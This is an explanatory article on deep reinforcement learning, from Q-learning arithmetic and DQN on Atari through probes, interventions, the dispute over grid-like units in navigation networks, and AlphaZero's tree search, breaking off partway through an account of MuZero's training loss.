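# What deep reinforcement learning systems learn about the world, and how far they are from general intelligence

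## How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives after acting. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network with many layers, which interprets what the program observes, estimates future reward or chooses actions. The program tries an action and receives a number as its reward, without being told which action was correct. A training procedure then adjusts the network so that it tends towards actions that bring a higher total reward.

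Much of the field's best-known work comes from DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google. Its programs learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, and in March 2016 its Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that the laboratory wanted agents with human-like performance and generality, and that its agents already constructed their own knowledge from raw input. There is still dispute over how much such agents know about their surroundings and how far they are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human mental ability. A single screen of a video game can illustrate most of the terms needed to follow this dispute.

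### One screen of Breakout

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball knocks out. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a system called DQN on Breakout and six other games. Their set-up illustrates each basic term of reinforcement learning.

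The *agent* is the learning program. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and observes, here an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels sixty times a second, and each picture is an *observation*. The agent responds with an *action*, one of the moves the game allows (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). It then receives a *reward*, a single number that reflects the change in the score.

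The *state* is the complete situation on which the environment's next step depends. A single screen doesn't capture it, because a still picture of a ball shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore treated the whole sequence of screens and actions as the state, though in practice they gave the network the last four frames. Sutton and Barto use the term more loosely in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, where they encourage readers to think of the state as whatever information the agent has about its environment.

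An agent that cared only about the next reward would play badly, since a good paddle move may pay off a hundred frames later. RL therefore works with the *discounted return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9 the second reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the tenth by about 0.39. If every reward is 1 and the rewards never end, the total is then 10 instead of infinity, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

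A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. A *value function* estimates the total discounted future reward from a situation, or from an action taken in it. Moving the paddle left may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value if it is the only way to keep the ball in play. Designers set the reward, but the agent has to estimate values from experience. Sutton and Barto regard efficient value estimation as the most important component of nearly all the methods they cover. They also warn against using rewards to teach the agent how to reach its goal, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

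### One update by hand

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and revises the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in, "max" picks out the best action available there, and α (alpha) is the learning rate.

Suppose the old estimate for moving left is 2. The agent moves left, collects a reward of 1 and reaches a state where its best action has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the value of moving left based on this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is called the *target*. The old estimate is 3.5 below the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of that error, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. If the agent had the same experience again and nothing else had changed, the estimate would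 rise to 2.665.

This caution is needed because one outcome may be luck, and the 5 in the calculation is itself only an estimate. Q-learning improves its estimates using other estimates, and real rewards tie them to what actually happens. As a result, a reward is slow to affect the estimates for earlier actions. If every estimate starts at zero and the only reward lies at the end of a long path, the first successful run changes only the estimate for the last action. The estimate for the action before it can change only in a later run.

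The agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it will never find out that its estimates are wrong. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. Sutton and Barto illustrate the effect of this with a walk along a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, right along the edge, but the agent sometimes falls off because one choice in ten is random. A related method called Sarsa, whose estimates take those random choices into account, learns a longer and safer route and collects more reward during training. Q-learning's values describe the best policy available, which can differ from the one the agent is following.

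### From a table to a network

A program for noughts and crosses can store its estimates in a table, with one number for each position, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Mnih and colleagues gave their network four grey pictures of 84 by 84 pixels as input, which is 28,224 numbers. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible inputs would have more than 8,000 digits. A table that large would not fit in memory, but the bigger problem is that nearly every screen the agent meets is new to it. A table has nothing useful stored for a new screen, even one that differs from a familiar screen by a single pixel. The agent therefore needs *generalisation*, which is good performance in situations that were not in its training experience.

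A deep network replaces the table with a formula that takes pixel values as input. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function, and the last layer outputs one estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the weights. Because there are far fewer weights than possible screens, changing one weight alters the estimates for many screens. What the network learns from one screen can therefore carry over to similar ones, but it can also spoil estimates that were already good.

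*Gradient descent* is the procedure that sets the weights. Take the update above: the network put out 2, the target was 5.5, and the squared error is 3.5² = 12.25. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which that error would grow if the weight increased slightly. This list of rates is the gradient. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats with another experience. Written out, with θ for the weights and ∇ for "gradient of", the step is

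θ ← θ + α [target − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The table is a special case in which each entry is its own weight, so the gradient is 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for all others. Small steps matter more with a network than with a table, because the network cannot fit every screen exactly and has to balance its errors across them.

In Q-learning, the target comes partly from the network being trained, so each correction can shift the next target. This difficulty is specific to RL, since in ordinary supervised learning people supply the right answers and the targets don't change. For networks of this kind, there is no general guarantee that the estimates will converge, and early attempts often failed for that reason.

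The hidden layers sit between the pixels and the action values. A *representation* is the pattern of activity in these layers that stands for the input and that the outputs depend on. It cannot contain more information about the screen than the pixels did, but a good representation makes the useful facts easy to get at and discards much of the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by comparing a picture of a lion with a page of raw computer code for a picture of the same lion. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to run only from the picture.

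### Where the knowledge comes from

A machine's designers can build knowledge into it, or the machine can copy knowledge from human data or find it by acting. Real systems mix these sources, and claims that a system has "discovered" something depend on telling them apart.

Mnih and colleagues wrote that their network learned from nothing but the video input, the reward, the signal that a game had ended and the set of possible actions. That is a fair description of the data, but the designers also cropped the picture to the playing area, decided that four frames at a time were enough, and counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. They also chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture. This builds in the assumption that a ball can be recognized the same way wherever it appears.

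An agent can rely on human data even when it learns from its own actions. In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever reaches one. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016), the agent started training from points that human players had reached, so people had already done the hard part of the exploring.

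Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used all three sources to decide how much to bet on certain clues. Its engineers chose the features that described the game, such as the three scores and the money left on the board. They built imitation opponents from a fan-made archive of nearly 300,000 clues. Watson then learned its value function from millions of simulated games against them. Sutton and Barto report that in simulation Watson won 61% of games with a hand-made betting rule, 64% with the learned values, and 67% when it also used a live estimate of its accuracy in the category.

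Agents also differ in what they are designed to learn. A *model-free* agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, and its design includes no explicit predictor of its environment. A *model-based* agent has such a predictor, called a *world model*, and can use it for *planning*, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible future actions.

These labels describe a system's design and don't show what its trained network contains. Sutton and Barto write that model-free systems cannot even think about how their environments will respond to a single action. But they also point out that a simple learner at noughts and crosses, with no model of its opponent, comes to set traps several moves deep, achieving the effect of looking ahead without doing so. Networks that play skilfully could therefore contain very different things, and researchers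 have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

### Reading a network, and testing the reading

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network trained to play Breakout registers the direction of the ball. They freeze the network, run it on a few thousand screens, and record the activity of one layer each time. They label each record "left" or "right" using the ball's direction in the emulator. On some of the records they train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recover the label from the activity, and they test it on the rest. A *linear* probe can only compare weighted sums of the activity, so it can do little computation of its own. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

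A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio trained probes at each stage of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random weights alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. One baseline that a result has to beat is therefore the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Another baseline tests the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language network. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not encode the random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%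 and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe's success is weak evidence about ELMo because it could learn random tags almost as well. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower on selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

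The baseline also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning. Success depended partly on how early in the chain a hidden state came, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained comparison probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than the comparison probes. The equivalent for Breakout would be to shuffle "left" and "right" among screens with the ball in the same place, in case the probe had only learned where on the screen balls tend to move left.

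Even a probe that beats all these baselines shows only that the information is available. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using a middle layer of the language model Llama-3-8B, and notes that later layers can still produce a wrong answer. One reading is that the model had determined the truth and later processing overrode it. A more cautious reading is that the probe found a difference that the later layers did not rely on.

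To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. In the Breakout case, they would leave the screen alone, shift the layer's activity until the probe's output flipped from "right" to "left", and let the remaining layers run. If the paddle then heads for the spot where a left-moving ball would land, the network was using that activity to track the ball. Alternatively, they can copy the activity from a run in which the ball really was moving left. As a baseline, they should check that a shift of the same size in a random direction does not have the same effect. A very large shift may also produce activity that never occurs in play, in which case they could conclude little from the resulting behaviour.

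Negative results from either method are harder to interpret. A linear probe can miss a fact that the network encodes nonlinearly, and an intervention on one layer can fail because a second copy of the information reaches the output by another route.

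## What a network learns to see from reward and from prediction

DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, learned its representation of each game from reward alone, which makes it a simple case for studying what a network does and doesn't learn from reward. In 2015 DeepMind presented a larger version of the 2013 system and extended the test from seven games to 49.

### From pixels to action values

The input is the stack of four grey frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames at once, so it can respond to a moving edge as well as a still one. It slides across the picture four pixels at a time and produces a 20 by 20 map of where its pattern occurs. Two more layers of 64 filters each reduce the 32 maps to 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers.

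A unit at this stage responds to an area of only 36 by 36 pixels. In Breakout, that is too small an area to include both a ball near the bricks and the paddle at the bottom. The network can relate the two only in the next layer, where each of 512 units receives all 3,136 numbers. This is the last hidden layer, and the value of each action is a weighted sum of its 512 outputs. The network has about 1.7 million weights, about 95% of which lead into those 512 units.

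Training reduces the following loss:

L(θ) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

This is the squared error of ordinary Q-learning, averaged over a batch of 32 experiences, except that the target is computed with θ⁻, the weights of a second copy of the network. This copy, the *target network*, stays frozen for 10,000 updates and then receives the current weights. Without it, raising the value of one screen also tends to raise that of the next, almost identical screen, which raises the target in turn, so the estimates can keep rising.

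The batches come from *experience replay*, which Mnih and colleagues had already used in 2013. The program stores each step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a memory and trains on steps drawn from it at random, so a single step can contribute to many updates. In the 2015 settings, the program drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones and so used each step about eight times on average. Random draws also keep the agent's latest behaviour from dominating the training data. If the current estimates are highest for moving left, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen, and training on the newest frames alone would fit the weights to that side and make them worse for the other.

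DeepMind measured how much replay and the target network contributed. On Breakout, the average score was 317 with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither. With both in place but a single linear layer instead of the deep network, the score was also 3. The hidden layers were therefore essential, but they learned something useful only when the training procedure kept the targets and the data steady.

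DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch for each one. On 29 of them, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, with random play counted as zero. It averaged 401 points on Breakout, compared with the tester's 32, but scored no points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,367. Each network trained on about 38 days of play, far more than a person needs.

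### What reward keeps and what it drops

The researchers wanted to find out which screens produced similar activity in the trained Space Invaders network, so they ran it for two hours and recorded the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer. They then drew a flat map of these recordings with t-SNE, a method designed to keep points that are close in the original 512 dimensions close on the map. Neighbours on the map were mostly screens that look alike. But near the end of a level, screens with quite different arrangements of the orange bunkers, which shelter the player from enemy fire, also landed close together and received similar values. The researchers thought this was because the bunkers hardly matter by then.

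Some of this follows from the design, because the action values are weighted sums of the 512 activities, so two screens with nearly the same activity must receive nearly the same values. But nothing in the design requires screens that look different to produce similar activity, so the bunker example is evidence about what training did. The researchers also mapped half an hour of human play, and the human's screens fell into clusters that overlapped with the agent's, so the representation extended to situations that another player had created. A map like this is only an observation of the network, and it cannot establish which features the agent's choice of action depended on.

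The values the network assigned to actions also hint at what it learned. In Pong, a video table tennis game, it valued every action at about 0.7 while the ball was far away. When the ball was close and the paddle could reach it only by moving up, the value of moving down fell to −0.9. To produce that difference, the hidden layer had to encode something about the ball's position relative to the paddle.

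The arithmetic of training explains why such facts get into the network. For a given action the output is

Q(s, a) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂

where the h's are the activities of the hidden units and the w's are that action's weights. If the estimate is 3.5 too low, gradient descent changes the earlier layers so as to raise each activity in proportion to 3.5 times its weight. A unit whose weight is zero gets no push at all. Features grow when they reduce the error in predicted return, and two screens that lead to the same returns for every action can share one pattern of activity at no cost.

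In Breakout, bricks are worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on the row, but DQN's designers counted every gain as +1 during training, so the network didn't have to predict how many points a brick was worth. Training on reward doesn't actively erase facts the network doesn't need, though. Random filters preserve much of the picture, as Alain and Bengio's untrained network illustrated, so a probe might find facts in DQN that training on reward didn't put there.

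When rewards are rare, a network learns few features from them. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before the score changes. Until then every reward is zero, and a network that outputs zero for every screen and action fits the data perfectly. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so the error and the gradient are both zero, and training does nothing to help the network distinguish a ladder from a skull.

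Hosu and Rebedea attribute the difficulty to exploration strategies such as DQN's occasional random actions. If reaching the key took ten correct choices in a row from 18 possible actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The odds are better in the real game because many different sequences reach the key, but DQN never found one that earned it a score in the final test.

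### Extra tasks for the same network

An agent can learn from the images it receives even when it earns no reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on extra tasks alongside the game. Their agent, UNREAL, builds on A3C, a method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and one network outputs both a policy and a value. The network includes an LSTM, a recurrent layer whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. The extra tasks use the same convolutional layers and LSTM as the game, so the policy can use whatever those layers learn from them.

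*Pixel control* divides the picture into small cells and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels the most. It uses Q-learning with the amount of change as the reward, so it can learn even if the score never changes. A door that opens or a wall that grows larger as the agent approaches changes many pixels, and the network has to represent such things to predict how its actions affect them.

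*Reward prediction* shows the network three successive frames from memory and asks what reward came next. *DARLA* (2017), a study of how agents transfer skills between environments, describes how the training draws these frames from moments close to a reward, so that rare rewards come up more often than they did in play. *Value replay* simply trains the agent's value estimate again on stored experience. The full loss is a weighted sum:

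L = L(A3C) + λ₁ L(pixel control) + λ₂ L(reward prediction) + λ₃ L(value replay)

The weights λ set how strongly each task shapes the common layers. On Labyrinth, a set of first-person tasks in 3D mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance and learned roughly ten times faster than the agent without the extra tasks. On Atari it averaged 880% of human performance, but its median was 250%. A few games with very high scores account for much of that average. The maze results are better evidence that the extra tasks helped the network learn its surroundings.

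Pixel control has a weakness because the pixels that change most are not always the ones that matter. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that giving this task too much weight biases the features towards whatever changes the picture, and could lead the agent to seek out places full of random motion. Such an agent would be drawn to a flickering screen on a wall, for example.

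Mirowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, chose tasks closer to the problem at hand. They trained a maze agent to estimate a coarse map of the distances in front of it and to recognise when it had returned to an earlier location. Both tasks helped it navigate, but they also brought in human knowledge, because the designers had decided in advance that depth and familiar places were worth representing.

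### Predicting what comes next

DQN's input covers only a fraction of a second. That is enough for Breakout, where the whole playing area is on the screen, but an agent in a 3D building sees only part of its surroundings at a time and has to remember the rest. An LSTM can in principle hold such a memory. But if it is trained on reward alone, it learns to remember an early observation only if that information helps the agent get reward later and the training procedure connects the two moments.

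MERLIN, an agent that Greg Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learns what to store separately from how to act. At each step it compresses what it perceives into a short code and writes the code to a memory. The researchers trained this part to reconstruct the agent's observations and predict the next code from earlier ones, and also to estimate future reward. The policy could read the memory, but training the policy did not change what was stored. In one set of tests, the agent searched a maze for a goal and was then moved to a random place. The agent returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, so its memory held useful information about the maze.

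Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, studied more directly what an agent's memory learns to represent through prediction. A *belief state* is a summary of everything the agent has observed so far, from which it can estimate the parts of the environment that are out of view. They trained a recurrent network to maintain this belief state, together with a generative model that produced whole images of what the agent should see after a series of actions. The belief state captured the layout of the 3D environment and the agent's position and orientation in it. The agent also needed substantially less experience than strong model-free agents on several tasks.

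Gregor and colleagues found that stable representations depended on predicting several steps ahead and on having a model expressive enough to produce detailed images. The next frame of a video is nearly the same as the current one, so a network can predict it fairly well by copying. To predict the view after an agent turns around and walks ten steps, the network must have stored what was behind the agent.

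Training on prediction therefore pushes a network to represent things that have not yet affected the score. But producing whole images takes a great deal of computation, and much of it goes to wall textures and other details that no decision depends on. To compete with model-free agents, Gregor and colleagues had to devise a training scheme that needed less computation. A later family of designs, JEPA, predicts representations instead of pixels.

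### Grid cells in an artificial navigator

Gregor and colleagues found information about position in the activity of a whole network. A better-known DeepMind study, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), claimed more specifically that individual units had come to resemble cells in the brain. The study was based on *grid cells*, which neuroscientists had discovered in rats in 2005. A grid cell fires at many places as the animal moves around, and these places form a regular hexagonal lattice over the floor. Other cells in the same part of the brain respond to head direction or to the edges of the space, while *place cells* in the neighbouring hippocampus fire at one or a few locations.

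The network's task was *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. A simulated rat ran around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and the network, an LSTM, received the rat's speed and rate of turning. It had to output the activity of a set of artificial place cells and head direction cells, which the researchers calculated from the rat's true position and heading. This part of the study used supervised learning, not RL. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training.

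Banino and colleagues found that 129 of the 512 units in the layer between the LSTM and the outputs had significantly hexagonal firing patterns. These units fell into three clusters, with average spacings of 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each spacing was about 1.5 times the next smaller one, a ratio within the range reported for rodents. Fewer units resembled head direction cells or border cells. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without regularisation such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at every time step.

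Neuroscientists have proposed that patterns with different spacings let an animal work out a direct route. For example, a circular track might have 12 places, numbered 0 to 11, and two codes, one repeating every 3 places and the other every 4. Each place's codes are its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4, so an agent at place 3 has the codes 0 and 3, and a goal at place 10 has the codes 1 and 2. Subtracting the agent's codes from the goal's gives 1 and −1, and −1 is the same as 3 because the second code repeats every 4 places. The only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 1 and 3 is 7, so the goal is seven places ahead. The calculation uses only the two pairs of codes, so it works even if the agent has never travelled that stretch of track.

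Banino and colleagues built the network into an RL agent to test whether it could navigate in this way. The agent learned its policy from reward, while the grid network kept learning from place-cell and head-direction targets. A second LSTM chose the actions. It received the 512-unit layer's current activity and the activity recorded when the agent last reached the goal.

When the researchers replaced the stored goal activity with activity sampled from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled the spot where it should have found a goal. This intervention is good evidence that the agent used the stored activity as a destination. It doesn't show that the grid-like units in particular were responsible, because the researchers had replaced the activity of the whole layer. To test those units, they silenced the most grid-like ones and, for comparison, units without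 grid patterns. The results were consistent with the prediction that silencing the grid-like units would do more harm.

In mazes whose layout changed with every episode, the agent reached the goal more often than the comparison agents and a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors. Two further mazes, modelled on experiments with rodents, tested whether the agent would take shortcuts. In one, the agent had been taking a roundabout route to its goal. When several doors opened, it took the most direct way through. In the other, the shortest corridors had been shut at both ends throughout training, so the agent could neither enter nor see inside them. The researchers then froze the network's weights and opened the corridors, and the agent went through them to the goal. An agent with place-cell input in place of the grid network did not show these abilities reliably.

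### The dispute over the grid units

The shortcut results concern behaviour, so they don't depend on whether the network's units resemble grid cells. Banino and colleagues had also claimed that grid-like representations emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate", which was soon disputed. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training method and the format of the position output. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a lenient threshold. Most networks learned to track position, but few had any such unit.

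What made the difference was the target. Networks that had to report plain coordinates did not form grids, and neither did networks trained on artificial place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared with a particular target in which each place cell is active around its centre and inhibited in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues explained this with an older analysis of pattern formation. In one dimension, subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one gives a profile whose strength at each spatial frequency k is

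f(k) = α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the narrow and the wide curve and α₁ and α₂ are their heights. A single bell curve is the first term alone. It is strongest at k = 0, which means no repetition at all. Subtracting the wide curve removes mainly the low frequencies, and with suitable widths and heights the peak moves to some k above zero. The training then favours a pattern that repeats at that spacing. In the simulations the spacing of the grids followed the width that the programmers had chosen for the target, so it couldn't count as a prediction about the brain.

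The networks lacked other features of real grid cells. Almost all the networks that developed grids had only one grid spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells several firing areas each, of varied sizes, as real place cells have, the grids vanished but the networks tracked position just as well.

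These results bear less directly on Banino's network, which used bell-shaped targets together with dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed Banino and colleagues' report that the grids in that design disappeared without dropout. By contrast, in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like units in vision-based navigation networks and even in networks for non-spatial tasks, given suitable training settings. If a network with no spatial task can have grid-like units, finding them in a navigation network is poor evidence that it has a metric map.

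The defence came from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, whose networks were among the main targets of the criticism. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they argue that path-integrating networks develop hexagonal grids when their units cannot have negative activity, and they derive this from the mathematics of pattern formation. They replied to Schaeffer that his simulations agreed with the theory, since grids appeared where the theory predicted them and nowhere else.

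Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this was a theory about the targets, since simple networks with no movement signal also form grids when trained on the same targets. They added that even within the range the theory allows, whether grids formed depended on the random starting weights. They also examined a newer program from Sorscher's group, which resembled Banino's network and formed square lattices from bell-shaped targets. Lowering the dropout rate or the learning rate, or changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), removed the lattices but left path integration intact.

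A later review of the literature, Dorrell and Whittington's *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), partly supports both sides. They don't consider fine-tuning a fatal problem, since the brain might simply use the required settings. They consider the choice of target more serious, because real place cells fit a plain bell curve better than one with an inhibited ring, and there is currently no evidence for the link that the theory needs. They conclude that path integration helps explain grid cells, but only when combined with a precise code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates.

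The arrangement of grid cells gives an intuitive reason for including path integration. Grid cells in one group have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. If one is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies a step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. A code built from irregular firing locations would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. In animals, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact impaired path integration, which also supports a link between the two.

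That evidence about brains doesn't vindicate the artificial networks. In the published peer review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a reviewer objected that the article does not clearly separate two uses of such a model. Researchers can assume the biological limits and test whether grid cells serve a proposed function, or assume the function and work out which biological limits produce grid cells. The reviewer noted that critics had faulted Sorscher's group, among others, for trying to do both at once with their networks.

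For artificial agents, the most useful result in this dispute may be that the large majority of networks tracked position without any grid units. Schaeffer and colleagues expect different systems to learn similar abstract variables when a task requires them, but see no reason why single units should match, because a network can spread the same variable over its units in many ways. A probe for position could succeed on thousands of their networks where a search for hexagonal units would find none.

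More recent work on navigation has looked for units that serve particular functions instead of units that fire in a lattice pattern. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) compares heading straight for a remembered goal with following learned transitions from one place to the next. The agents came to switch between these strategies much as people do. The researchers then recorded the agents' LSTM units in four environments with different landmarks, testing among other things whether a unit's activity depended on which quarter of the space the agent was in. They report that groups of units serving each strategy had developed spontaneously. This supports the idea that RL can produce a capacity for direct navigation, even if no unit in the agent resembles a grid cell.

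## Agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it

MERLIN and the agents of Gregor and colleagues used prediction to improve their memory but did not plan with their predictions. To plan, an agent needs a world model that can predict the results of actions it has not taken.

Researchers also use the term "world model" for other things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that output observations and actions together. It adds that even a policy can be seen as containing a model of the world.

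Three of these senses matter here. The first is the predictor inside a model-based agent. The second is a simulator separate from any agent, which has no goal of its own and produces an environment for a person or program to act in, as a video game does. The third is knowledge implicit in a policy, which Richens and colleagues argue any sufficiently general agent must have. Researchers can compare the output of a predictor or simulator with what really happens. Implicit knowledge is harder to establish because it has no separate output.

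### AlphaZero: planning with the rules supplied

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind gave it a perfect simulator, so it does not have to learn how a move changes the board. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's search relies on the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game is over and who has won.

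What AlphaZero has to learn is judgement. One network takes the position and produces two outputs. The first is a policy, a probability for each move. The second is a value, an estimate of how the game will end. A *Monte Carlo tree search* then uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and one branch per move, and extends the tree by one position in each *simulation*. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the move with the highest score:

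score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value that the search has found so far after move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. The search has tried the move n(a) times, out of N tries for all moves from that position. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected. (The 1.25 rises slightly in very long searches.)

Suppose a chess player has two legal moves, A and B, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Both moves start with a score of zero, and the search breaks the tie in favour of A. The simulator makes the move, and the network values the new position at 0.6. A still has the higher score, so the second simulation follows A again and continues to the opponent's most likely reply, which is checkmate. The simulator scores this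 loss as 0, so A's average value falls to 0.3 and B now has the higher score.

| Simulation | Moves followed | Value found | A: average (tries) | B: average (tries) | Next score of A | Next score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 (1) | 0 (0) | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A, then checkmate | 0 | 0.3 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.654 | 0.707 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (1) | 0.733 | 0.933 |
| 4 | B and a reply | 0.5 | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (2) | 0.800 | 0.833 |
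| 5 | B and two more moves | 0.5 | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (3) | 0.859 | 0.780 |

By then A's bonus has grown enough for the search to try A once more. The search finds the checkmate again, and A's average drops to 0.2. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move it plays, and most would go to B.

The search also produces the training data. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but after five simulations A had 0.4 of the tries and B had 0.6. AlphaZero trains its policy to match these shares. The policy error is the cross-entropy, −0.4 ln P(A) − 0.6 ln P(B). It is 0.754 with the network's current probabilities and falls to a minimum of 0.673 when they match the shares. AlphaZero trains its value estimate to predict the final result of the game.

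AlphaZero plays both sides of every training game, so it needs no human games and its opponent improves as fast as it does. A better network makes the next search more accurate, and that search supplies better targets for training the network. All of this depends on a simulator of the game, so the method does not carry over directly to a robot or an industrial plant, where nobody can write down the rules.

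### MuZero: learning the dynamics

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, replaces the simulator with a network that learns how the environment responds to actions. It consists of three functions:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers. In Atari games its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g three times, starting each time from the latest hidden state. The tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that its nodes are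 hidden states instead of positions.

To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes its first position with h, and feeds g the five actions that the player really took next. It then adds up three errors at every step:

L = sum over k = 0 to 5 of [reward error + value error + policy error]

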